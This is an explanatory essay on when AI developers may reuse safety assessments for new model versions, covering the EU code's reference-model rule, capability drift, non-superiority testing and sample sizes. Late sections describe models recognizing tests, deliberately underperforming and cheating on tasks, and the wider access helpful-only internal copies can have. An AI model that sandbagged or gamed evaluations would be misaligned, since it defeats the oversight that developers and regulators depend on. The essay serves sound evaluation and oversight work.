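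What the new version has to match also depends on why the developer accepted the reference model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes an "inability argument", that a model lacks a dangerous capability, from an argument that the finished product reliably refuses dangerous requests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on the inability argument for novel biological weapons and on safeguards for known ones. To reuse the judgement about novel weapons for a successor, Anthropic would need to compare the two models' capabilities. For known weapons, it would also need evidence that the safeguards still worked.

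A new version that is weaker overall can still be better than its reference model at one dangerous skill. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that two models with slightly different strengths may enable more harm together than either could alone. A new version that was no better at anything would add little to such a combination, so the danger comes from skills that the developer didn't test.

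Changes around the model can raise the risk without any change in capability. For example, if a model gives harmful health advice in one conversation in a million, ten times as many conversations will produce about ten times as many cases. A change in the model's tools or in how a company releases it can matter even more, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers retest the affected parts after such a change instead of relying on earlier assessments. In the invented example, the biology argument fails because of version 3.1's weakened refusals until the company repairs them.

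Finally, the threat may have changed since the reference model was tested. If a scientist publishes a laboratory method that removes the step where most attackers used to fail, a model's help with the other steps becomes more useful. Both models may now be too dangerous, even if the new version is no more capable than the reference model. In that case the developer also has to reassess the reference model, which may already have millions of users.

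Lee and colleagues also propose a pattern for arguing that a system remains safe after an update. The developer follows a formal change process, compares the new version with the old one, keeps ongoing safety indicators within preset limits, and records who approved the result. The comparison is weak because the developer only has to find no statistically significant decline in safety, which it can do with a test too small to detect a decline. Their pattern for comparing a system with another accepted system is better because the developer has to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any difference is within a margin. The developer also has to justify its choice of comparison.

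### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The European code of practice contains a formal version of this argument. Under the rule drafted by Samwald and colleagues, a company compares a "similarly safe or safer model" with a "safe reference model". The code uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The company makes a separate comparison for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for one but not another.

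A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It has been through the full assessment, the company has judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. A model that went on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 doesn't need any of this.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models. It also assumes it for another developer's model if the company has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the weights.
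- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models weakens the rule, because a company can use a reference model that never had a proper assessment. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a system card, meets the first condition by its release date alone. The exception probably does limited harm in practice, because today's leading models are far more capable than those of early 2025. It mainly helps companies that release small, cheap models.

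The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The company doesn't reasonably foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario" for it.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
- The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

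A company can meet the benchmark condition even if the new version is slightly more capable, because it may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially increase the risk, and it has to decide for itself what is minor. The condition about differences is easier to meet if a company investigates less, because it will know of fewer differences. The code partly makes up for this by requiring "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement errors and missing information about the reference model.

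A company whose model qualifies is free of several duties:

- It doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk.
- It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after launch to look into that risk, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, it doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months.
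- It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

The company still has to do its own assessment before the model goes on the market. In its Model Report, it also has to justify the choice of reference model and the comparison. The EU rule is therefore narrower than a claim that excuses a developer from the full assessment altogether.

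Exempting these models from outside evaluation makes some sense, because there are few good evaluators and their time is better spent on a new frontier model than on a weaker one. But if the company's comparison is wrong, the exemption excludes the people most likely to notice. The public may not see a summary either, so the AI Office would have to find the mistake from the company's own justification.

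A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the duties it skipped. This is a long time for a company that releases an update every three weeks. Other parts of the code still apply in the meantime, so the company can't leave an unacceptable risk alone for six months.

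It is unclear how the rule applies to minor versions. European Commission guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. An update made by further training is therefore not a new model, so the rule fits a separately pretrained model better. For an update, the company instead has to determine whether the update has materially changed the existing model, which requires much the same comparison.

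### How small gains add up

A developer also has to choose which earlier version to compare with. Google DeepMind uses the last fully assessed checkpoint. A developer that uses the previous version instead can miss large gains in capability.

Suppose a company allows each version to score up to 5 points above its predecessor on a hacking test. Each version really gains 2 points, and the test measures this exactly.

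| Version | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over last fully tested model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last fully tested model | 40% | – | – |
| First update | 42% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second update | 44% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third update | 46% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fifth update | 50% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Eighth update | 56% | 2 points | 16 points |

All eight updates pass when the company compares each with its predecessor, although the model gains 16 points in total. At three weeks per update, this takes 24 weeks, so even a six-month limit wouldn't trigger a full assessment in time. If the company instead compares every update with the last fully tested model, the third exceeds the margin and gets a full assessment.

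If the third update passes that examination, it becomes the new reference model for hacking. The sixth update, at 52%, then exceeds the margin again. The company has to examine two of the eight updates, which is manageable. But at each examination the experts have to judge whether the model's ability is acceptable in itself. If they approve the third update because it is only slightly better than the last model they approved, and later approve the sixth for the same reason, they will recreate the original problem with larger steps.

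Statisticians call this kind of drift bio-creep when it occurs in drug trials. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it was at most 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

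In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every two updates left both measures 1.25 points worse. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended significantly worse than they started. Rules that compared each update with every previously approved version kept this decline under control.

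Feng and colleagues considered the danger especially great because developers can see earlier results while they design the next update. The same is true of AI companies. If a company's staff know that the margin is 5 points, they can release a version that gains 4, even without meaning to cheat.

In their second simulation, the updates first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Because the rule compared each update only with the original version, it allowed them to lose much of what they had gained. This problem matters less for dangerous capabilities. If a model becomes worse at hacking and then returns to the reference model's level, the company has already accepted that level. It only has to make sure that it didn't relax any safeguards in between.

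### Drift across the industry

Drift can also happen between companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts measuring a new model's risk against a fixed historical standard with measuring how much risk it adds to what already exists. The second approach can lead to "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly argues that when companies compare new models with the most dangerous ones already available, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

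Models with published weights are a clear case, because old copies remain available and each release can make the next look less important. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to base such releases on comparisons with the company's previous open release.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed standard could hold back a developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is an argument for a moving standard, but it concerns how much risk a company should accept and doesn't make the new version any more similar to the old one. A company that wants to accept more risk should say so openly rather than hide the decision in a comparison.

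A competitor's model is usually a poor reference model because a company can rarely know how well the competitor tested it or which safeguards are in place. The EU rule's condition about knowing the reference model would therefore exclude most competitors' models. Yet Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

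### Comparable rules for medical devices and transport

American regulators have long used a similar argument for medical devices, including those that contain AI. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), a study of updates to AI medical devices, describes the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate can be the manufacturer's own earlier version.

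Harvey (2023), in *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?*, criticizes the process for producing long lines of devices whose manufacturers all claim equivalence. According to the copy of the article on his company's website, Hardian Health's *Is the US 510(k) process robust enough for AI?*, recalling a predicate could create a "failure waterfall", weakening the basis for the equivalence claim of every device that relied on it, directly or through other devices.

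An AI developer can have the same problem. If it discovers in August that its experts missed a dangerous ability in version 3.0, it has to find every later version that relied on their work. This is easy if it has recorded the reference model for each version and domain. Otherwise, somebody has to reconstruct the list from old messages, which is slow. Under the EU rule, a model that qualified only by comparison probably can't serve as a reference for another, because it may have skipped parts of the full assessment. This would prevent long chains of comparisons, though the code doesn't address the point explicitly.

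The analogy with medical devices is imperfect. A device has a stated intended use, so a regulator can judge whether two devices do the same job. People use a general-purpose model for many jobs, and its developer did not intend the dangerous ones.

European transport regulators have another rule, known by its French initials as GAMAB ("globally at least as good"). Williams and colleagues cite it as a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The rule works well for trains because the best trains tend to get safer, which makes it stricter over time. But the most advanced AI models tend to become more capable of causing harm, so the same rule applied to their capabilities would become looser every year.

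### Choosing a reference model

A model that scored well below the danger threshold makes a better reference than one that scored just below it. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 60% on a hacking test and allows a new version to score up to 3 points higher than the reference model. If the reference model scored 30%, a new version within that margin can score at most 33%, and it would remain well below the threshold even if better tools added another 10 points. If the reference model scored 58%, a new version within the margin could score 61% and cross the threshold even without better tools.

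The company could respond by limiting the margin to a tenth of the distance to the threshold. That would be 3 points for the weaker reference model and 0.2 points for the stronger one. Few tests could detect a rise of 0.2 points, so in practice the company would have to send every successor of the stronger model to experts.

Sometimes the reference model's own results are inconclusive. Williams and colleagues recount that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it was still determining whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. Comparing Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 could therefore support Anthropic's decision to keep the same protections, but it couldn't show that the new model was below the threshold.

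Lee and colleagues warn that arguments by analogy weaken as systems diverge in design or context. Two models with equal scores may still have quite different abilities that the tests don't measure. If the models come from the same pretraining run, their untested abilities are more likely to be similar, though further training can still change them.

The reference model must also have been acceptable under the same conditions of use. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to trusted partners with some safeguards lifted. If another company showed that its public chatbot was no more capable than a model it had released only to trusted partners in this way, that would not be evidence that the chatbot was safe for everyone to use.

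Sometimes the experts examined an earlier checkpoint rather than the released version. The company should then compare the new version with that checkpoint. In the invented example, version 3.1's biology score of 62% is within 3 points of version 3.0's 61%. But if the checkpoint that the biologists tested had scored 58%, the score would have risen 4 points since their work, and the company couldn't reuse their results without further review.

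A company should choose the reference model before it sees the new scores. Otherwise it can search its old models for one that makes the update pass.

### Why a clearance weakens with time

Better prompts and tools can bring out more of a model's capabilities after its release, so *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended repeating a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months.

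These improvements can mislead a developer in two ways. For example, a reference model might score 40% on a hacking test in March. By September, better tools might raise its score to 52%, and a new version might score 53% with the same tools. If the developer compares the new version's 53% with the old 40%, it will attribute to the update a gain that came almost entirely from the tools. If it tests both models with the March tools, it may get 40% and 41% and conclude that nothing has changed.

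The company should instead test both models with the September tools. The one-point difference between them then supports the claim that the new version is no more capable. The reference model's score rose by 12 points, so its old clearance may no longer hold, and experts need to examine the model again before the company relies on it.

Attackers also improve by sharing jailbreaks, learning which tasks a model does well and combining it with newer models. Defenders improve too, and a model that could exploit a certain flaw is less dangerous once most companies have fixed it. An old clearance can therefore be too strict or too lenient, and the developer has to check which.

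Each claim should therefore record the date, tools and kind of access it covers, and the events that would invalidate it. The EU code already requires a Model Report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For version 3.1's biology claim, the list might include a new tool for planning laboratory work, a successful jailbreak of either version, and a mistake found in the biologists' original tests.

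## Measuring whether a new version is more capable

Developers usually compare test scores to show that a new version is no more capable than its reference model, but scores vary by chance. A model may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a different set of tasks would have produced a different average. The developer therefore has to work out how much more capable the new version could be, given the scores it observed.

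### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a company gives its reference model and a new version the same number of hacking tasks, 50 each. The reference model completes 15 (30%) and the new version completes 18 (36%). If the two models were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 6 points about half the time. The difference is therefore not statistically significant by an ordinary test, and a busy team might report that the models are equally capable.

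But the same scores are compatible with a large improvement. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the rise is about 21 points. A limit calculated this way lies above the true rise in about 95% of comparisons. The new version's true success rate on such tasks might be as high as half. The difference would have been significant at the usual 5% level only if the new version had completed at least 25 of the 50 tasks.

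The less a company tests, the easier it is to find no significant difference. If each model attempted ten tasks, and the new version completed seven and the reference model three, the difference would still not be significant.

Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that tested whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference. Only 23% of the studies used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

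### The non-superiority test

Drug companies use a non-inferiority test to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. For dangerous capabilities, a higher score is the bad outcome, so a developer needs the reverse, a non-superiority test, to show that a new version is not much better. This test can show that any improvement is smaller than a margin the developer chose in advance. *Through the looking glass* points out that showing two models are exactly equal would take an infinite sample.

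The two hypotheses are:

> H₀: p_new − p_ref ≥ M
>
> H₁: p_new − p_ref < M

Here p_new is the share of all tasks of this kind that the new version would complete, p_ref is the same share for the reference model, and M is the margin. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the new version is better by at least M. The developer has to assume this until the data rule it out, so the burden of proof is on the developer. In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that the models are equal, so a weak test would let the developer keep that convenient assumption.

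The developer rejects H₀ and clears the version only if

> d + z × SE < M

where d is the observed gain in the score and SE is its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in d. The number z sets how cautious the test is. With z = 1.645, a version whose true gain exactly equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing, and a version with a larger gain has a smaller chance. The left side of the inequality is the upper confidence limit. If the two models attempt separate sets of tasks,

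> SE = √[ s_new(1 − s_new)/n_new + s_ref(1 − s_ref)/n_ref ]

where s is each model's observed score and n is the number of tasks it attempted. In the example, SE is 9.4 points, so the upper limit is 6 + 1.645 × 9.4, or 21.4 points. With a margin of 5 points, the version is nowhere near clearance. That doesn't prove it is more capable, only that the company lacks the evidence to skip further testing.

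Statistical software often prints two-sided intervals instead. A tester can use the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval, which gives the same 5% error rate. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes this method for medical trials.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026) compared each model's scores on 900 matched puzzle items in English and Korean. Four models had significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 that scored high enough to compare passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. A developer with a very large test will often find real gains that are too small to matter.

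The European code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models allows scores to be equal "within a negligible margin of error". A company could read this as permission to pass any model whose score isn't significantly higher. Under that reading, a smaller test would make the rule easier to meet. The word "negligible" favors a stricter reading, in which the upper limit has to be close to zero.

### Choosing the margin

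The margin should be based on the harm that a rise in the score might cause. *Superiority and non-inferiority* defines the margin in medicine as the smallest difference that matters to patients and doctors. For a hacking test, the company could ask experts which additional tasks would make a real attack noticeably easier, then work out how many points those tasks are worth. According to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, a margin tied to such a criterion is easier to defend than a round number.

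The same rise in a test score may not always represent the same increase in danger. On a test of complete attacks, a rise from 0% to 5% means the model can now sometimes do something it never could before, whereas a rise from 60% to 65% may only mean an attacker has to try slightly fewer times. A company may therefore need a smaller margin for some tests than for others.

If the company sees the scores before choosing the margin, it can pick one that the new version passes. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) sets out statistical methods that allow for this, but fixing the margin in advance is simpler. The company should also publish the smallest margin its results would have supported. In the 50-task example that is 21.4 points, from which a reader could see that the test was too small. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*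 (2026) reports its comparisons in this way. Its margin was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some of its results were so uncertain that even an observed difference of zero would have required a margin of 0.023 to 0.029. Anyone planning a test can do this calculation beforehand to avoid running one that no version could pass.

### How many tasks the test needs

The number of tasks depends on the margin, the accepted error and the power, which here means the chance that a truly equal version passes. The formula is

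> n = (z_α + z_β)² × V / M²

For a 5% error rate, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.842. V is the variance of the difference on a single task. If the models attempt separate tasks and both score near 30%, V is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. A 5-point margin then requires about 1,040 tasks per model. Doubling the margin to 10 points cuts that to about 260.

The company can use far fewer tasks if it gives both models the same ones. A task that both complete or both fail contributes nothing to the difference, and only the tasks on which they disagree add uncertainty. If the models disagree on 15% of tasks, V is 0.15 and about 370 tasks are enough for a 5-point margin. The reduction depends on how alike the models are. Two models whose successes were unrelated would disagree on 42% of tasks, and using the same tasks would not reduce the number needed.

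| Margin | Separate tasks, per model | Same tasks, 15% disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | About 2,890 | About 1,030 |
| 5 points | About 1,040 | About 370 |
| 10 points | About 260 | About 90 |

These figures are for two equally capable versions, but most updates are meant to improve something. If the new version is really 2 points better, it has only a 44% chance of passing a 370-task test with a 5-point margin. The company needs about 1,030 tasks to raise that chance to 80%.

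The invented company's quick check was therefore less conclusive than it looked. Version 3.1 scored 1 point above version 3.0 in biology, and the company allowed a rise of 3 points. If the versions' results differed on 15% of the questions, the test would need just over 1,000 questions to put the upper limit on the rise below 3 points. With fewer, the company shouldn't have reused its biologists' results based on the scores alone. In AI research the score rose 2 points, and the company would need about 4,000 tasks to put the upper limit below 3 points. A company that can't build a test that large should send the update to experts, as this one did.

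### Getting the uncertainty right

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out statistical methods for comparing language models, including asking each model the same questions. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated that under plausible assumptions a test with 969 independent questions would detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, and suggested that new tests contain at least 1,000.

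A company with a small test can detect smaller differences between models by having each model attempt every task several times. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions could reliably detect only differences of 13.2 points or more. With ten answers per question from each model, this fell to 7.5 points. Further repeats help less and less, because they reduce the uncertainty about how a model does on these tasks but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In this example, even with unlimited answers, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect would be about 6.6 points.

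Related tasks cause a more serious problem. If 20 hacking tasks all involve the same kind of flaw, a model that learns about the flaw may improve on all 20 at once, so they provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated tasks. Statisticians allow for this with clustered standard errors. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. A test with that much clustering needs about nine times as many questions to be as precise as a test with unrelated questions.

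*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that the usual method also gives error bars that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, and recommended alternatives. The 21-point limit from 50 tasks is therefore approximate. Many dangerous capability tests are this small because experts have to write the tasks.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If a developer underestimated its standard errors by that much, a version exactly at the margin would have a 16 to 26% chance of being cleared instead of the intended 5%.

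A developer can check its method in two ways, both of which *Calibrated Instrument* took from earlier work. It can compare two separate runs of the reference model to see how much the results differ by chance. It can also test a model it knows is stronger. If the results show that model as no more capable than the reference model, the developer can't rely on the method to catch a stronger update.

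Government bodies have published guidance on some of this. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice guide from an international network of AI testing institutes, advises testers to calculate how many items they need, run several trials per item and report the uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses statistical models to separate the difficulty of the questions from other sources of variation. A NIST overview distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its generalized accuracy, or accuracy on similar questions beyond the benchmark. A claim that a new version is no more capable needs to be based on generalized accuracy, since attackers won't confine themselves to the test questions.

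The NAAIMES guide excludes the interpretation of results, so it includes no guidance for developers on what margin to use or when to clear a version. Free software can do much of the arithmetic. *evalci* (2026) describes a library that calculates sample sizes, compares models on the same items and adjusts for clustering.

### Several domains and many versions

A new version has to pass in every dangerous domain, so its chance of failing by bad luck grows with the number of domains. Suppose a company runs independent tests in five domains, each with 80% power. A new version truly equal to the reference model would pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Two-thirds of harmless updates would go on to further testing, and staff would soon learn to treat a failed test as a false alarm.

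To give an equally capable version an 80% chance of passing in all five domains, the company needs about 96% power in each. With a 5-point margin and 15% disagreement, this takes about 675 tasks per domain instead of 370, for a total of almost 3,400.

Requiring a pass in every domain does limit the chance of clearing a dangerous version. If a version's hacking ability has risen by the full margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the hacking test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all five. So the company doesn't need a stricter limit for each test when it adds domains. It would need one if it cleared each domain separately and reused old expert results wherever the version passed. If the version's ability had risen by the full margin in all five domains, the company would then have a 23% chance of wrongly clearing at least one.

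Repeated releases also increase the risk. If a company releases twelve versions a year and each is truly at the margin, it has a 46% chance of wrongly clearing at least one of them. That is a pessimistic case, because most updates will probably be below the margin or well above it. To limit the yearly chance to 5% even in that case, the company would have to keep the chance of error to about 0.4% per version, which raises the number of tasks needed from 370 to about 730.

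The 46% also assumes that the twelve comparisons are independent, which they aren't if the company reuses one set of scores for the reference model. If that model scored 3 points too high by chance, every later version's improvement would look 3 points smaller than it is. The chance of at least one mistake might be lower than 46%, but the company could repeat the same mistake all year. It can avoid this by rerunning the reference model for each comparison.

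A developer may also be tempted to add tasks and test again after a version narrowly fails. Each retest gives a dangerous version another chance to pass by luck. If the company wants the option to retest, it should plan for this beforehand and divide the permitted error between the two tests, for example 2.5% each.

### Tests that both models already pass

More tasks won't help if they are too easy. If the reference model scores 97%, the new version can gain at most 3 points, so a test with a 5-point margin cannot detect an excessive rise. Researchers call such a test saturated. Very hard tasks can also fail to show an improvement. Both models could score 0% even if the new version had learned nine of the ten steps in an attack.

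Models can pass as equivalent on a saturated test even if their abilities differ. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), people graded models' answers. Eight models scored near the top of the scale, and all 28 possible pairs of them passed as equivalent within 5 points. Those models may have been equally good, but the scale left little room for any difference to show.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures a benchmark's saturation with an index based on how close the best models' scores are, relative to the uncertainty in those scores. When the index is near 1, chance variation can hide differences between the models. The mathematics test MATH-500 had an index of 0.92 and the general test LiveBench 0.99, while the difficult Humanity's Last Exam had 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap*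 (2026). Newer benchmarks were only a little less likely to be saturated, at about 43% of those less than two years old compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

Saturation can make the uncertainty very large if testers extrapolate beyond the hardest tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2026 it estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It had estimated about 5 hours for the previous version, Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed the wide interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated. No developer could have used an upper limit of 66 hours to argue that the improvement was small. In that respect, the time horizon was less misleading than a percentage score near 100%, which would have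 looked precise.

A new set of tasks can narrow the interval. In January, METR (2026) expanded its tests and cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Even so, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

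By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. METR has since added harder tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still says the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

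When a model is near the limit of a test, the choice of formula also affects its estimated capability. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This assumed better performance than the model had actually shown, yet the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 because the few failures on easy tasks had distorted the fitted curve. A developer comparing two versions should therefore look at the results on individual tasks as well as any summary figure.

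### Unequal elicitation

The company also has to try equally hard to get the best performance from both models. Its staff have usually had months to find good prompts and tools for the reference model. If they reuse these for the new version, they may underestimate its capabilities and wrongly clear it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some models scored up to 0.08 lower on questions that other researchers had selected for GPT-4.1 than on questions chosen for each model. The oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study differed by only 0.05, so the choice of questions could affect a score more than the choice of model.

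NAAIMES therefore advises testers to keep the grading identical but allows them to vary the prompts and settings when measuring what a model can do at its best. To support a claim that a new version is no more capable than its predecessor, testers should give each model its own best setup and a similar amount of effort. The company should record that effort in hours or number of attempts, or nobody will be able to check the comparison later.

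Testers also need separate tasks for this preparation. If they adjust the prompts using the same tasks they report, they may find prompts that work well on those tasks but few others. NAAIMES suggests reserving 20 to 30% of the items for the final test as a starting point. At those percentages, a company that needs 370 tasks for the final test would have to build between 1,230 and 1,850 in total. NAAIMES adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages, so a company with a large supply of tasks can use a smaller share for tuning.

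Technical faults can have the same effect as weak elicitation. A model may perform worse on one provider's servers than on another's, for instance because the first has compressed it to save money. If the company tests a new version on a faulty setup, the fault may hide a real improvement.

### More computing at use

Testers also need to give each model the computing power its users will get, which for version 3.1 includes twice as much time to reason. METR checks whether a model had enough computing power during testing before accepting the results.

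An attacker can also try the same task many times. Suppose the reference model completes a hacking task on 5% of attempts and the new version on 8%, a rise of 3 points that is within a 5-point margin. If an attacker can make 20 independent attempts and recognize a success, the chance of succeeding at least once is 64% with the reference model and 81% with the new version, a difference of 17 points. The company should therefore set the margin based on the number of attempts a realistic attacker could afford. This number may increase sharply if the new version is cheaper.

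A model's attempts at the same task are not fully independent. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would have helped mainly on the tasks with mixed results. Testers can identify these tasks by running every task several times. METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. A company that releases an update every three weeks could do this, but it would have to automate most of the work.

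### Gains that the comparison misses

A company may miss an improvement by testing the wrong domain. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization, found that progress had accelerated on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. It warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A biology test might therefore show no change after an update that made the model much better at hacking.

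An average can also hide a large gain within one domain. Suppose a hacking test has 400 tasks, ten of which involve one rare but dangerous skill. The old version fails all ten, the new version completes all ten, and their results on the other tasks are the same. The average rises by 2.5 points, with an upper confidence limit of about 3.8 points. Because that limit is below the 5-point margin, the new version passes.

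METR tested Opus 4.6 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On the four public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not fully mastered, the average success rate rose from 25% with Opus 4.5 to about 97% with Opus 4.6. When METR excluded its public tasks, which made up about 15% of the total, its estimate of the new model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the scores were genuine. The model seems to have become particularly good at optimization problems, and a test without them would have missed much of the gain.

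The company should therefore list the skills it is most worried about and report each one separately. There won't be enough tasks for a proper non-superiority test of every skill. But experts can look at any task that the new version completes reliably and the reference model never did, because one such task may matter more than the average of all the others.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct than these other problems. Suppose the reference model can complete 40% of hacking tasks and performs at its full ability. The new version can complete 50%, but it recognizes the test and deliberately fails a fifth of the tasks it could have done. Both models score 40%. If the company adds more tasks, the confidence interval for the difference between them will narrow around zero, and the company will become more certain that the new version is no more capable,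 which is wrong.

Newer models tend to be better at recognizing tests. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. Google's models improved from 0.76 to 0.87. The study doesn't include the latest models, and it measured how well models recognize tests when asked directly, which they may not try to do during an ordinary test.

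A model's awareness of being tested can also change during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. Comparing two checkpoints of the same model could therefore give misleading results, even though their abilities are likely to be similar.

It is less clear how often models act on this knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that recognizing a test measurably affected safety-related behavior in models with published weights. But the study measured awareness in six ways, and the results were barely correlated. A company therefore can't rely on a single measure of awareness to subtract its effect from the capability scores.

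A model that recognizes a test may also look for a way to cheat, which can raise its score. If the reference model cheated and the new version solved the tasks honestly, equal scores would hide an improvement. Testers should read the transcripts of both models and correct the scores for cheating before comparing them.

METR used such a review when it tested GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in the results. Reviewing a model's written reasoning works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and models can recognize a test without mentioning it.

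A developer can also check the comparison using its access to the model's internal workings. Researchers have found patterns of activity associated with awareness of being tested, and suppressing them in one model almost stopped it from mentioning tests. A developer could repeat the comparison with these patterns suppressed in both the new version and the reference model. If the new version's score then rises much more, the original comparison was misleading. If neither score changes, that is weaker evidence that the comparison was sound, because the method may have removed only the model's remarks about tests and not its awareness of them.

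## Testing before a model is used inside the company

Even an accurate comparison of a new version with its reference model can come too late, because the company's staff and automated systems may have been using the new version for weeks before the pre-launch assessment begins. Companies have good reasons to start early, since a model that writes code and runs experiments speeds up work on its successor. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected this to help whichever company was already ahead. They also thought companies might release less to the public to protect such a lead, and that some models might never be used outside the company.

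The version that staff use can also be more dangerous than the product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often give researchers helpful-only copies, which rarely refuse requests. Staff may be able to rewrite the model's instructions. Unlike a customer's chatbot, the model may also be able to edit experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems on the company's servers.

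### How a model can do harm before launch

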